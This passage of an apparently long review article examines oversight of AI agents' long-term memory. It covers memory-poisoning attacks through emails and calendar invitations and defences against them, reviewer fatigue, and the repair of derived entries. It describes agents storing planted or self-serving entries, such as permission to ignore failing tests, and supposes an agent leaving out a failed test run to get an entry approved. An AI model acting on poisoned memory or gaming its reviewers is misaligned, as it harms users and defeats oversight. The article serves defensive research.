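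When an agent saves an entry, it often loses the information about whether the user confirmed it. Chen and colleagues tested two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, each with two models. Of the proposals that the agents kept but the user had never acknowledged, 86 to 100% were stored as confirmed information or as facts about the user, depending on the agent and model.

Suppose the coding agent had asked, "Should I ignore these integration failures from now on?", and the developer had replied with a request to fix a button. The agent might then save "User allows integration failures to be ignored." A reviewer who checks the entry before it is saved, with the conversation open, can see that the developer gave no such permission. When the entry is first read, the same developer might remember this, but a colleague couldn't, and its claim of user permission would make it look more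 trustworthy than the original flaky-tests note. An auditor would have to find the old conversation to check the claim.

Having the conversation available didn't help the models much. When they had the full history, the relevant evidence was accessible in 71% of their errors. Chen and colleagues then gave the models only the proposals, with or without a label showing whether the user had accepted each one. They counted a pair of cases as correct only if the agent acted on the accepted proposal and asked for confirmation of the ignored one. With its reasoning mode on, DeepSeek got 7% of pairs right without the label and 73% with it, but Gemini hardly improved.

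Memory systems could store a similar label with each entry, for example "suggested by the agent, no answer from the user". A reviewer at first read or audit would then see what was obvious when the entry was written. The label would have to be accurate, so the agent, which may have misread the conversation, shouldn't be the only one to fill it in.

### False alarms on harmless conversations

A filter that rejects everything catches every bad entry, so detection rates mean little without the rate of false blocks. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured false blocks alone by running several defences only on harmless conversations from LoCoMo, a standard test of long-term memory. The agent then had to answer questions about the conversations.

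Two of the defences used a language model. The write filter checked each turn of the conversation, along with the speaker's name, before the agent extracted memories from it. The read filter checked each memory the system retrieved for a question and could keep it out of the context.

Over three runs, the write filter blocked 9 of 2,250 turns (0.4%), the same three in each run. The read filter dropped 169 of 7,650 retrieved memories (2.2%), but this affected 14.9% of the questions. An outside annotator who didn't know how the agent had answered examined a sample of 50 dropped memories. The memory's content justified only 2 of the drops, and in both cases the annotator was unsure and Bhowmik decided. Another 26 drops removed something relevant to the question.

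Most of these mistakes did no visible harm. In 3 of the 26 relevant cases, the agent answered wrongly where the undefended agent had been right, and overall accuracy did not detectably change. A team that measured only accuracy would not have noticed that its filter was withholding good memories.

These figures seem to favour checking entries when they are written, but they don't show that checking them when they are read is worse, because the read filter saw neither the question nor the turn that the memory came from. It had only a short sentence and a prompt warning that some memories might be planted. The main argument for waiting until an entry is read is that the reviewer can then see the task, which this filter couldn't. Bhowmik acknowledges that the two filters differed in their prompts and inputs as well as their position, and suggests giving read filters the question and the source,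 but hasn't tested this.

The read filter also judged memories again each time they were retrieved, so it dropped each affected memory 2.4 times on average. A first-read gate would decide only once, but permanently withholding an entry by mistake could do more damage than withholding it temporarily a few times.

The experiment does show that a memory's text alone is poor evidence of whether the memory is bad. A program that judged memories without their source or purpose treated ordinary ones as suspicious. A person who sees only "failures can be ignored" on an approval screen would probably do better than this filter because they know the project, but the screen would give them as little information as the filter had.

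### Three saving policies, with and without a read screen

A defence called AM-Sentry gives its read filter more information. *When Agents Remember Too Much* tested AM-Sentry against planted entries that reached office assistants through emails and calendar invitations. Without a defence, the agents stored about 98% of the planted entries, and about 60% later changed the agent's behaviour.

AM-Sentry has three policies for deciding what to save. In the loosest, a model judges whether the entry is likely to be useful. In the middle one, a model gives the entry four scores, which are combined in a formula. In the strictest, a model scores the entry on a seven-point checklist that includes its source, its potential for harm and whether it contradicts other memories, and a second model then checks whether the entry has manipulated the first. Each policy can run with or without a screen that examines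 memories when the agent retrieves them. This screen does have access to the current request, and it checks for irrelevant memories, embedded instructions, contradictions and unverifiable claims from untrusted sources.

| Saving policy | Without the read screen: planted entries stored | With the read screen: attacks that changed behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness only | About 80% with DeepSeek, 97% with GPT-5.4-mini and nearly all with Gemini | Similar to the four-score policy; no average stated |
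| Four scores | 70–84% with Gemini, as low as 71% with GPT-5.4-mini, little change with DeepSeek | Similar to the usefulness policy; no average stated |
| Seven-point checklist | 15% on average, but 77% with Llama 3.1 8B | Below 12%, but 20% with Llama |

The strictest policy was the main reason the three more capable models caught planted entries. Llama couldn't apply the checklist reliably, and under the loosest policy it blocked legitimate entries as well as planted ones.

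The two result columns measure different things, so the drop from 15% to below 12% doesn't show how much the read screen helped. If 15% of planted entries are stored and 60% of those take effect, as they did without a defence, about 9% of attacks would succeed without the screen. For Llama, the same calculation gives about 46%, compared with 20% with the screen. The screen probably helped there, although Llama was already less likely than the other models to act on planted entries.

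The formula in the middle policy shows why an entry like the flaky-tests one is hard to classify:

usefulness = 0.6 × future use + 0.4 × trust

vulnerability = type × (1 − origin)

The policy saves an entry if its usefulness is above 0.4 and its vulnerability is below 0.6. Suppose the model gives the flaky-tests entry 0.5 for both future use and trust, which makes its usefulness 0.5. The origin scale covers users and various senders of emails and invitations but has no option for the agent's own conclusions, so the model might choose "unknown", which scores 0. The policy would then block the entry if the model labelled it an instruction, which scores 1 and makes the vulnerability 1, but save it if the model labelled it a fact, which scores 0 and makes the vulnerability 0.

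The sentence is both a fact and an instruction, so whether it passes depends on which of the two the model treats it as. Splitting it into two entries before scoring would solve this, because the model would then pass the observation about the tests and reject the permission to ignore failures. A human reviewer would probably benefit from the same split.

Phrasing affects other filters too. When the researchers asked a ChatGPT model to look for malicious instructions, it detected 85% of the planted texts that gave orders but only 6% of those that presented the same content as information. They caution that their attackers didn't know about AM-Sentry and didn't try to get around it.

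A second check adds little if it relies on the result of the first. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter for a medical records agent that gave each entry a trust score when saving it and used the same score when reading it. With GPT-4o-mini, the filter rejected all 23 candidate entries, good and bad. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 entries, 54 of them malicious, and gave them all the maximum score, so the filter would have removed none of the malicious entries at reading.

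These are older models, but newer ones wouldn't remove the problem. A person would have the same problem if they saw "approved" next to an entry at first read and took the earlier reviewer's word for it. The later check adds something only if it uses evidence the earlier one didn't have, such as the current task.

### Entries that mislead only in combination

Suppose the coding agent's memory contains three entries: a merge needs a passing test suite, the repository has two suites, and the unit suite is the usual one to run before a merge. Each entry is reasonable, but an agent that loads all three may conclude that it can merge code while the integration tests are failing. To prevent this, a write filter would have to reject at least one of the entries, and there is no obvious reason to reject any of them.

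Gao and colleagues measured this with 1,227 test cases and ten models. Some cases used a single bad entry, some used several entries that were harmful only together, and some used an entry that stayed harmless until a particular situation arose. The table shows how often the agent gave the answer or took the action the attacker wanted.

| Defence | Single bad entry | Combination | Dormant entry |
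|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Consistency check before saving | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Source-based ranking at retrieval | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% |
| Both of these plus a filter for unusual entries | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

The write check nearly eliminated attacks that use a single bad entry. It was much less effective against combinations of entries and dormant entries, though it still more than halved their success. Gao and colleagues say it was less effective because nothing in these entries is clearly wrong when the agent saves them.

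The retrieval defence worked slightly better than the write check against combinations but had almost no effect on the other attacks. It gives less weight to entries from unreliable sources when choosing what to load. This probably works against combinations because they fail if any one of their pieces isn't loaded. When an attack needs only a single bad entry, lowering that entry's rank a little often isn't enough to stop it.

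That defence is a poor substitute for a reviewer at first read, because it doesn't check what the loaded entries would lead the agent to do in the current task. A person who saw the three notes about test suites beside a failed integration test could check that. The experiments involved only programs, so they don't show how often people would notice the problem.

The researchers also removed the planted entries and ran the tasks again, much as an auditor would. The agent's answer changed from bad to good in 95.7% of cases with a single bad entry, 88.9% with a combination and 92.2% with a dormant entry. An auditor can't expect to do as well, because the researchers already knew which entries to remove.

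The replay can still tell an auditor something about how two entries work together. Gao and colleagues calculate an interaction score for each pair:

interaction = effect of removing A + effect of removing B − effect of removing both

Suppose an effect of 1 means the fault disappears. If the agent needs both entries to go wrong, removing either one is enough, and the score is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If the entries are copies of each other, the fault disappears only when both are removed, and the score is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. The average in the combination cases was 0.176, so the entries tended to depend on each other. Audits should find such combinations more easily than the duplicated entries that the replay method in *MemAudit* failed on, because testing one entry at a time already points to each necessary entry.

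### When sources agree on something false

A reviewer at the write gate may see that an entry has a reputable source, or that two sources support it. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliable these signs are. In its simulations, six agents share a memory store over six rounds, and an automated policy decides which of their claims to admit. A separate agent then answers a question using only what is in the store.

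When the store contained one false claim and no competing true one, this last agent repeated the false claim in 97 to 99% of cases across all four model families in the study, including Claude Opus 5. The agent had no other source of information, so the figure would be lower for a coding agent that can inspect the code. But the result suggests that models don't doubt a stored claim merely because it might be wrong.

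When a true claim was present beside the false one, the agent gave only the false answer in 15% of cases, though it often mentioned both claims. This supports showing the reviewer related entries at first read. Li and colleagues could measure this protection in only one type of scenario, where an authoritative source later confirmed the truth.

The policies were mostly poor at telling true claims from false ones. When Claude Opus 5 served as both the agents and the judge, the judge admitted 47% of false claims and 44% of true ones. With Llama, the figures were 33% and 32%. Both judges rejected most claims, whether true or false, so a test that planted only false claims would have made them look quite effective.

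The best policy admitted claims from authoritative sources, such as official registers, if nothing contradicted them. Across the four model families, it admitted 12 to 16% of false claims and 13 to 48% of true ones. With Llama, the two rates were almost identical. The policy also depended heavily on correct source labels. In one set of tests, the last agent never adopted a reworded copy of a false claim when it was labelled as web text, but adopted it in 70% of cases when it was labelled as register text.

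Other policies required two independent sources. They rejected word-for-word copies but usually admitted reworded ones, which they counted as separate support. To test whether better provenance would solve this, Li and colleagues gave one policy perfect information about which sources had copied from others. It then refused both kinds of copy, but still admitted 95% of false claims that had independent support, compared with 90% of true ones.

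A reviewer can use provenance to spot a copied claim or an untrustworthy source, but two honest sources can be wrong in the same way. If two developers have each told the agent that the integration tests are flaky, the claim will look well supported at the write gate, even though both may have misread the same fault in the payment code. The reviewer needs information from outside the memory store to recognise this mistake.

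All the claims in these simulations were fictional, so the models had no prior information to check them against. A developer reviewing entries about their own project can draw on their knowledge of it. An auditor can also check an entry against its consequences. For example, duplicate refunds are strong evidence against advice to ignore the test, however many people gave it.

### Entries that suit the agent

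Most of these attacks came from outsiders, so they are limited evidence about entries an agent writes because its own aims have shifted. AM-Sentry and the source-based policies rely partly on signs that an entry came from an unfamiliar sender or a weak source. But an entry that lets the agent skip a failing test comes from the agent's own session, and the test log behind it is real.

The results of Qi and colleagues and of Chen and colleagues probably carry over best, because both studies used candidates from agents doing their ordinary work. But those agents had no particular reason to get their entries approved. An agent that did might attach the test run that passed and leave out the one that failed. The program that runs the agent should therefore collect the evidence, including the whole relevant part of the session.

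Automated judges may also miss bad entries if they use the same model as the agent. Bhowmik's filters did, and so did the main judges in Li and colleagues' simulations. This makes sense in an experiment, because a different model could change the results for reasons unrelated to the filter. But if training has taught a model to prioritise passing a task over doing it properly, another copy of that model may accept the agent's excuses. None of these experiments tested this.

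A reviewer at first read can see which check the agent is about to skip and whether skipping it would make the current task easier to finish, which a reviewer can't see when the entry is saved. Skipping a check to make the task easier may suggest that the agent's aims have shifted, but one case is weak evidence. An audit of many entries can show whether there is a pattern.

There seems to be no direct evidence on how well people recognise entries of this kind. Das and colleagues simulated their agents' bad aims, and Shao and colleagues wrote the convenient precedents themselves.

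Researchers could test this directly by training an agent on feedback that rewards shortcuts and collecting the entries it writes without prompting. They could then mix these with honest mistakes and sound entries, and give the same mixture to three separate groups of reviewers, with one group seeing the source, another the task, and the third what happened afterwards. Without such a test, nobody knows whether 80% is a reasonable guess for these entries or far too high.

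## What review costs people and the agent

The invented agent from the exposure example saves 200 entries a week, 4 of them bad, and reads 40% of what it saves. A write gate for that agent needs 200 reviews a week. A first-read gate needs 80, but each one interrupts someone in the middle of a task.

An auditor who checks the whole store every week rereads the old entries too, so the number of reviews grows from 200 in the first week to 400 in the second and 600 in the third. If entries expire after 28 days, it levels off at 800 a week. The daily audits that allowed almost no bad reads would take 11,600 reviews in the first four weeks, compared with 800 at a write gate.

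Auditing a random fifth of the new entries takes only 40 reviews a week. But a reviewer who catches 80% of the bad entries they see would find only 16% of all the bad ones (0.2 × 0.8), or about two every three weeks, and the agent would never have read most of those. If the reviewer instead picks 40 entries that the agent has already read, they would find just as many bad ones, all of them in use.

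The number of reviews also doesn't reflect the time people lose to interruptions. If each review takes 30 seconds, the write gate takes 100 minutes a week, which the reviewer can do in one sitting, and the first-read gate takes 40. The first-read gate therefore saves 60 minutes of review but causes 80 interruptions, which works out to 45 seconds saved per interruption. If people need longer than that to get back into their work, the first-read gate takes more time overall, despite needing fewer than half the reviews. If the entries come up four at a time, there are only 20 interruptions, and the break-even point rises to three minutes each.

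### Good entries that wait or get rejected

Suppose the reviewer clears the write gate's queue once a week. Of the 196 good entries, the agent would have read about 78, each an average of about 2.1 times before the end of the week.

useful reads lost = 78.4 × 15/7 = 168

The same wait prevents about 3.4 bad reads. Nobody has judged the waiting entries yet, so the wait prevents good and bad reads in the same ratio as the agent saves good and bad entries, here 49 to 1. The agent first reads an entry two days after proposing it, so it loses nothing if the reviewer clears the queue every evening. The loss therefore comes from slow review. A first-read gate causes a similar loss whenever nobody is there to answer, and an audit causes none.

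False blocks deprive the agent of useful reads even when the reviewer is prompt. If a reviewer at either gate wrongly rejects 5% of good entries, the agent loses about 106 useful reads over 28 days (78.4 × 0.05 × 27). With an 80% detection rate, the same reviewer prevents about 35 bad reads. The gate is then worth having only if a bad read does at least three times as much harm as a good read does good, before counting the reviewer's time. That is easy to believe of a note about ignoring failed tests, but much harder to believe of one about chart colours.

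### How much a program can take over

One way to reduce the work is to let a program save the clear cases and send only doubtful ones to a person. Qi and colleagues measured this trade-off on the 120 labelled candidates from their own project, of which people had marked 67 as safe to save. They report a false promotion rate for each policy:

false promotion = candidates saved automatically that people had not marked as safe / all candidates saved automatically

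The simplest policy in the table checks only a candidate's sources and scope. GovMem's own dependency-aware rule also identifies observations that share a prompt, tool or earlier source, and doesn't count those as independent support. "Review all correlated evidence" sends a person every candidate whose support isn't independent, and applies the source and scope checks to the rest. Some of the counts are calculated from the published percentages.

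| Policy | Sent to a person | Saved automatically | False promotion | Safe candidates saved without review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source and scope checks | 5 (4.2%) | 105 | 39 (37.1%) | 66 of 67 |
| GPT-5.5 judge | 45 (37.5%) | 72 | 7 (9.7%) | 65 of 67 |
| Review all correlated evidence | 59 (49.2%) | 61 | 2 (3.3%) | 59 of 67 |
| Dependency-aware rule | 83 (69.2%) | 31 | 1 (3.2%) | 30 of 67 |

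Replacing the source and scope checks with the GPT-5.5 judge requires 40 more reviews and keeps out 32 more candidates that people hadn't marked as safe. The next step down the table takes 14 more reviews and keeps out 5 more candidates. The last step takes another 24 reviews and keeps out one more, a difference that could easily be chance. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that their rule doesn't beat the simpler one here, though they think its detailed records could be useful for other reasons.

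The dependency-aware rule is probably less safe than the table suggests. On the 35 candidates the researchers held back from development, its false promotion rate was 11.1%, with a very wide margin of error. Its review burden was also hard to predict. In a simulated benchmark, the rule sent only 15.1% of candidates to a person, less than a quarter of the share of real candidates it sent.

At these review rates, the agent that saves 200 entries a week would need 75 reviews a week with the GPT-5.5 judge, 98 with the simple rule for correlated evidence, and 138 with the dependency-aware rule. The false promotion rates can't be applied to this agent directly, because only 2% of its entries are bad, whereas people declined to mark 44% of Qi and colleagues' candidates as safe. A much smaller share of what the program saved would therefore be bad.

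### What the filters cost in tokens

A program that screens memory also has running costs, mostly in tokens, the units of text that a language model processes and that providers usually charge for. In the experiment on harmless conversations, Bhowmik divided the tokens each filter used by the tokens the agent used without any filter. The write filter added 1.5% to token use, the read filter 3.0%, and both together 4.5%.

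The read filter cost more because it checked each of the ten memories retrieved for every question, 2,550 in each run, while the write filter checked 750 turns of conversation. If the agent had answered half as many questions from the same conversations, the two filters would have cost about the same.

A first-read gate would be cheaper than Bhowmik's read filter because it judges each memory only once. The agent stored about 1,130 memories per run, so even if it had read all of them, a program checking first reads would have added only about 1.3% to its token bill. The savings could pay for giving the filter the question and the original conversation, as Bhowmik suggests. These figures come from one inexpensive model and exclude the delay while the filter runs. Still, a few per cent of an agent's token bill is small compared with 100 minutes a week of a developer's time.

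### A two-hour trial with 132 people

The best evidence on what memory review requires of people comes from the trial of MemoSync, which shows developers the memory entries the agent proposes, the entries it selects for each turn, and an audit afterwards. Zhang and colleagues recruited people online who had used at least one AI coding assistant. They assigned 44 to each of three memory systems and balanced the groups by experience.

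In the automatic system, the agent saved and changed entries without asking, kept at most 50, and loaded all of them every turn. Participants saw a summary and could ask for changes but couldn't edit entries directly. In the second system, participants and the agent could both edit a shared plain text file, which the agent loaded in full every turn. The third group used MemoSync. All three groups worked with Claude Code running on DeepSeek V4 Flash.

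Each participant built two web applications, one for renting apartments and one for renting cars. Each project had two sessions, and in the second, participants added features such as booking or payment to the code from the first. After each session, participants rated how closely every stored entry matched what they had wanted the agent to remember. They also filled in two questionnaires on workload, one about checking the memory and one about controlling it. A model tested the finished applications against a benchmark's 30-point scoring guide. The study took participants a median of 131 minutes.

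| Average per participant | Automatic memory | Shared file | MemoSync |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task score | 47.7% | 51.1% | 59.8% |
| Match between stored and wanted content | 77.6% | 66.2% | 88.0% |
| Actions to check memory | 7.3 | 8.7 | 70.3 |
| Actions to control memory | under 1 | under 1 | 25.3 |
| Tokens used by the agent | 24.0 million | 20.9 million | 16.9 million |

MemoSync's task score was statistically significantly higher than those of both other systems, and about 2.6 points out of 30 above the shared file's. With no memory and nobody helping it, the agent scored about 50%. Automatic memory therefore seems not to have helped in this trial, although the researchers didn't test that comparison statistically. MemoSync also used the fewest tokens, even counting the extra model calls that propose, select and audit entries.

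The match between stored and wanted content should be interpreted more cautiously. MemoSync users had approved the entries themselves, so a close match is partly built in. When the measure also counted whether an entry applied to the right session or project, MemoSync still did better than the shared file, but its lead over automatic memory was no longer significant. A match also doesn't show that an entry is true or safe, since a developer who thought the flaky-tests entry was sensible would have given it full marks. The trial included no deliberately planted bad entries, so it doesn't show how many the participants would have caught.

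MemoSync users performed about 96 memory actions over the four sessions, or 24 a session, but their workload ratings were no higher than those of the other groups. Zhang and colleagues used equivalence tests, which check whether a difference is small enough to ignore, to rule out a difference of half a standard deviation or more, conventionally a medium-sized effect. A smaller increase could have gone undetected. The groups also didn't differ detectably in the time they spent on the tasks. The researchers suggest that people found the extra actions easy because the system showed them each decision instead of making them look for it.

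### A week on real projects

Nine developers then used MemoSync on their own projects for a week. They had to use it for at least two hours in total, and received $50 and free access to the models. Their interviews and activity logs give a better idea of how review fits into a working day.

Three of the nine developers mostly looked at the selected entries and the record of earlier turns before deciding whether to step in. Five more often went straight to editing an entry or marking it as mandatory, and one did both. One developer had previously kept a memory file that grew past 2,000 lines, too long to review in full, and found it easier to deal with a few proposals at a time. Another wrote a paper while the agent worked, and came back to find that the audit had flagged an entry the agent had failed to follow. The developer said that mistake would have gone unnoticed in their old workflow.

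Several people wanted fewer questions. Besides the two who wanted to skip confirmation for simple instructions, one thought the system should save a stated naming preference without asking, and another wanted it to correct errors found by the audit without waiting for approval. Zhang and colleagues attribute the excess questions to the underlying model, which asks about trivial changes because it is poor at judging what matters.

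Six of the nine people let the agent work for longer stretches in the second half of their activity and spent a smaller share of their actions on memory. Some said they had come to trust the agent with harder tasks. A good memory system may be supposed to have this effect, but the early stages of careless review would look the same, and a week is too short to tell which was happening.

### Why months of review may feel different

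The unchanged workload ratings warrant caution because each participant in the trial used only one of the three systems and could not compare it with another. Participants were also reviewing entries for practice projects that they would never have to maintain.

People may not notice when they are putting in extra effort. White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, had 20 computer science students read short Java programs, half of them with help from Google's Gemini chatbot. Every few seconds, a small motor on the student's arm or shoulder buzzed, and the student pressed a button on feeling it. People respond more slowly when their main task takes more of their attention. The students responded 11.2% more slowly with the chatbot, but their ratings of their own workload didn't change. They still responded 6.9% more slowly in a quiz after each AI-assisted task, when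 the chatbot was no longer available.

The students rated their workload with the NASA Task Load Index, and the MemoSync trial used a version of the same questionnaire. An unchanged rating is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that MemoSync placed no extra burden on users. The student results don't show that it did, since asking a chatbot about code is a different task from approving memory entries.

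Responsibility may also add to the effort. In interviews reported in *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026), practitioners said they worked harder because they had to check and justify AI output they were responsible for. "I need to look through the result line by line, I'm accountable for it," one said. Someone who approves entries for a team's shared memory might well feel the same.

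Over months, the greater risk is probably that reviewers stop looking closely. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' code changes to open-source projects, for up to seven months. From the first half of each person's reviews to the second, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. From the first tenth of people's reviews to the last, the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The median wait for a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours.

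Yu and colleagues think the longer wait more likely came from changes sitting in a queue than from more careful reading. They also found that approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient across the board. But the agents' code may have improved, which would justify approving more of it, and the researchers had no direct measure of its quality. The fall in comments is somewhat consistent with both better agent code and more lenient review of it.

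The median reviewer in that study did only 17 reviews. Someone reviewing 200 entries a week at a write gate would pass that number on the first day, though a one-line memory entry is much easier to check than a code change. If habit lowered the reviewer's detection rate from 80% to 60%, the bad reads that get past either gate would double, from 8.6 to about 17 over 28 days. A team could test for this by occasionally adding a known bad entry to the queue and seeing whether the reviewer stops it.

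Research on the permission prompts that agents show before running commands offers similar evidence. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving rather than from growing trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how agents handle users' files, found that in 80 of 290 reports the user had let the agent act without any prompts, because the alternative could be hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 reports, including some of those 80, the prompt hadn't given the user enough information to decide.

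Experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often, according to usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). They may have stopped checking every step and instead intervened when something looked wrong. For memory, that habit favours auditing and good records over a queue of approvals, but it works only for mistakes that are visible while the agent is working.

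### A limit on interruptions

If people can give only so many careful answers, a system could cap the number of questions it asks and choose them well. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026; not the group that built MemoSync) tested such caps, which they call interruption budgets. Eight language models handled customer-service and shopping tasks for simulated users, who revealed their preferences only when asked. Once an agent had used up its questions, it had to continue without asking more.

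The researchers charged every question one unit of attention, plus up to one unit if it was hard to read and up to one if it wasn't worth asking:

attention cost of a question = 1 + (1 − readability/20) + (1 − value/10)

A model scored each question's readability from 0 to 20 and its value from 0 to 10. A question has high value if the agent needs the answer, can't find it in the conversation or with its tools, and the user can supply it. As an example with invented scores, suppose a first-read gate asks whether a stored build command is still right. The question is easy to read (readability 18), but the agent could check the repository itself (value 2), so the cost is 1 + 0.1 + 0.8 = 1.9. Asking whether a failed refund test may be ignored is harder to read (readability 14), but only a person can decide (value 9), so the cost is 1 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.4.

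Two people compared 60 pairs of conversations that contained equal numbers of questions. Excluding ties, they judged the conversation with the higher attention cost to be more tiring 75% of the time. The value score accounted for nearly all of this result, while the number of words in the questions predicted which conversation was more tiring little better than chance, which suggests that pointless questions tire people more than long ones do.

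| Maximum questions per task | Reduction in attention cost | Share of total task reward kept | Share of the benefit of asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 86% | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 92% | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 94% | 80% |

The last column is more useful because agents earned much of the reward without asking anything. With one question, agents kept only about half of the extra reward that asking could add. Telling agents to ask sparingly, without a cap, reduced attention cost by only 16%. Caps helped less in research tasks where the user held many separate clues, reducing attention cost by an average of 15.6%.

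The researchers then had the agent check each proposed question against a record of the user's earlier answers. This reduced the demand on the user's attention by a further 13% at the same cap. The check removed 20% of the least valuable questions but only 5% of the most valuable ones. Without that record, a similar check made the agent's questions worse. A memory gate could likewise keep the reviewer's past decisions, so that the reviewer doesn't have to reject the same claim again when it is reworded.

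The users were simulated, and the agents asked them about preferences, not whether to trust a memory, so the percentages won't transfer directly. In the example, 80 first reads a week at five sessions a day average 2.3 per session. A cap of three reviews per session would cover an average session but not a busy one, and a cap of one would leave at least 45 entries a week unreviewed. The gate would have to withhold those entries until later or let them through unchecked.

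Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues exempted exchanges that the task's rules required, such as confirming a customer's identity. A first-read gate could similarly exempt entries that let the agent skip a check. A developer would then see the question about the failed refund test even if three questions about build commands had already reached the session's limit.

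## Which mistakes can be undone

Even a reviewer who gets only well-chosen questions will get some of them wrong. At each of the three review points, the reviewer can block a sound entry or approve a bad one. In an audit, blocking a sound entry means removing one that the agent already uses.

| Point | Mistake | What it costs | How to put it right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before saving | Rejecting a sound entry | The entry itself, unless the system keeps rejected candidates | Approve the kept copy, or wait until the agent learns it again |
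| Before saving | Approving a bad entry | Any later session may act on it or build on it | Remove it and everything the agent derived from it, then repair its effects outside memory |
| First read | Withholding a sound entry | The current task goes without it, but it stays in the store | Release it when it next comes up |
| First read | Releasing a bad entry | The current task may go wrong, and later ones too if the approval lasts | Withdraw the approval and redo the task, if its results haven't left the system |
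| Audit | Removing a sound entry | The entry, and perhaps sound entries that depend on it | Restore it from an earlier version or a reversible deletion |
| Audit | Leaving a bad entry in place | More bad reads until someone finds it | Remove it later, along with the extra effects |

Blocking a sound entry is usually easier to reverse than saving a bad one. The agent's work may have suffered without the entry, but somebody can restore it in a minute if a copy exists. A bad entry can lead the agent to send an email, publish a release or make a payment, and changing the memory store won't undo those actions. This is a reason to be strict about entries that could lead to such actions.

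### Keeping what a reviewer rejects

Review before saving is the only stage where wrongly blocking an entry can destroy information immediately. The sample code in Cloudflare's tutorial has functions to approve, reject and roll back a save, but none to restore a rejected one. In Munirathinam's memorywire, the operator's policy determines whether a rejection erases the entry or only hides it. Searches skip hidden entries, but they stay in the database, so a reviewer who changes their mind can still recover them.

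Hiding rejected entries seems a better default than deleting them, since they are short and take up almost no storage. But hiding isn't enough when an entry contains personal data that someone has asked the company to erase, so memorywire also offers permanent deletion for that purpose.

An automated system can also weaken a suspect entry and let it recover. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) tested this on agents with poisoned memories. An agent called EHRAgent answered 85.03% of questions correctly at the best recovery setting, but only 67.38% when weakened entries could not recover. The attack success rates were the same, so permanent weakening reduced accuracy without adding protection. For another agent, ReAct, accuracy was 61.20% at the best setting. Without recovery, it was 38.00%, and one of the attacks again succeeded every time. The researchers picked the best settings after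 trying several, so a team using this method on a new agent would probably see a smaller benefit.

### What one deletion leaves behind

Deleting the flaky-tests entry is easy, but by the time of the refund session the agent may have used it to write other things:

flaky-tests entry + "run the unit tests before each commit" → merge rule → release procedure

flaky-tests entry → repository overview → cached answer

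The merge rule is "Only the unit tests need to pass before a merge." The release procedure runs the unit tests, updates the version number and deploys. The repository overview is a one-page summary with the line "Testing: rely on the unit suite." The cached answer is a reply about what to run before merging, which the system saves so that it doesn't have to work it out again.

Someone who deletes the original and then searches for "flaky" will find none of these. The release procedure is the hardest of them to spot because its fault is a missing step, which a text search can't find. Other copies are even less visible. Systems that search by meaning store an embedding for each entry, a list of numbers representing its content, and a subagent may have its own copy of the claim.

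Ding and colleagues warn that nothing in a language-model agent prevents a deleted record from surviving in a derived store, and that a deletion request may reach only some copies. They list five properties that an agent with lasting memory should preserve, one of which is that deletions spread to derived records. They call rollback the rarest capability in the lifecycle they describe. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* points out that a researcher can demonstrate an attack with one successful path, while a team claiming to have recovered must address every place where the bad content could become active again. The survey found little evidence on repairing derived content or on what happens when the agent resumes learning after a repair.

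Deleting a single entry works when that entry directly caused the damage. When Gao and colleagues deleted the planted entry from the store and ran the search again, more than 90% of the incorrect responses recovered, similar to the replays described earlier. But the benchmark cases didn't have weeks of summaries built on the planted entry, so deletion may not work as well in an agent that does.

### Withdrawing first, then rebuilding

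*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to repair everything that depends on a bad source. The method needs a graph that records which items the agent used to produce each new item. When someone deletes or corrects an entry, the program follows the links and takes every descendant out of use at once, before checking which ones it can save. It then works out how to rebuild each one, for example by recomputing a cached result from its inputs or writing a new summary from the remaining sources. If too little remains to rebuild an item, that item stays out of use.

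Rebuilding costs money and time, so the program chooses what to rebuild:

maximise the sum of (value − λ × cost) over the rebuilt items

λ sets how much cost matters, and Zhao and colleagues mostly used 0.3. The program can rebuild an item only if it also rebuilds the withdrawn items on which that item depends. Suppose a developer has corrected the flaky-tests entry to "One integration test failed and then passed on unchanged code; cause unknown. Report further failures." The values and costs here are invented.

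| Withdrawn item | Needs | Value | Cost | Value − 0.3 × cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge rule | – | 1 | 4 | −0.2 |
| Release procedure | Merge rule | 5 | 6 | 3.2 |
| Repository overview | – | 3 | 2 | 2.4 |
| Cached answer | Repository overview | 0.5 | 3 | −0.4 |

The merge rule isn't worth rebuilding on its own, but the release procedure needs it, and together they are worth 3.0. The best choice is to rebuild those two and the overview, which brings the total to 5.4, and leave the cached answer out of use. This recovers 95% of the value with 80% of the effort of rebuilding everything. In a graph with dozens of items, the program finds the exact best choice with a minimum cut, a standard method for splitting a network in two by removing links with the smallest total weight.

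The program rebuilds items in order, finishing the new merge rule before starting on the release procedure. Each new version has to pass checks before the agent can use it. If one fails, that item and everything that depends on it stay withdrawn.

Zhao and colleagues tested this on recorded tasks from two benchmarks, ToolBench and MemoryArena. They tried six existing memory systems, including Mem0 and A-MEM. After a source had been deleted, corrected or replaced, these systems left 69.8 to 94.3% of the affected items available to the agent, and 92.4 to 99.7% of later actions used invalid information. Both figures were zero with MemoRepair by design, because it withdraws every affected item it knows about and the test gave it a complete graph. Its repair results are more informative. It restored more than 91% of what an attempt to repair everything could restore, using 57 to 76% of the resources.

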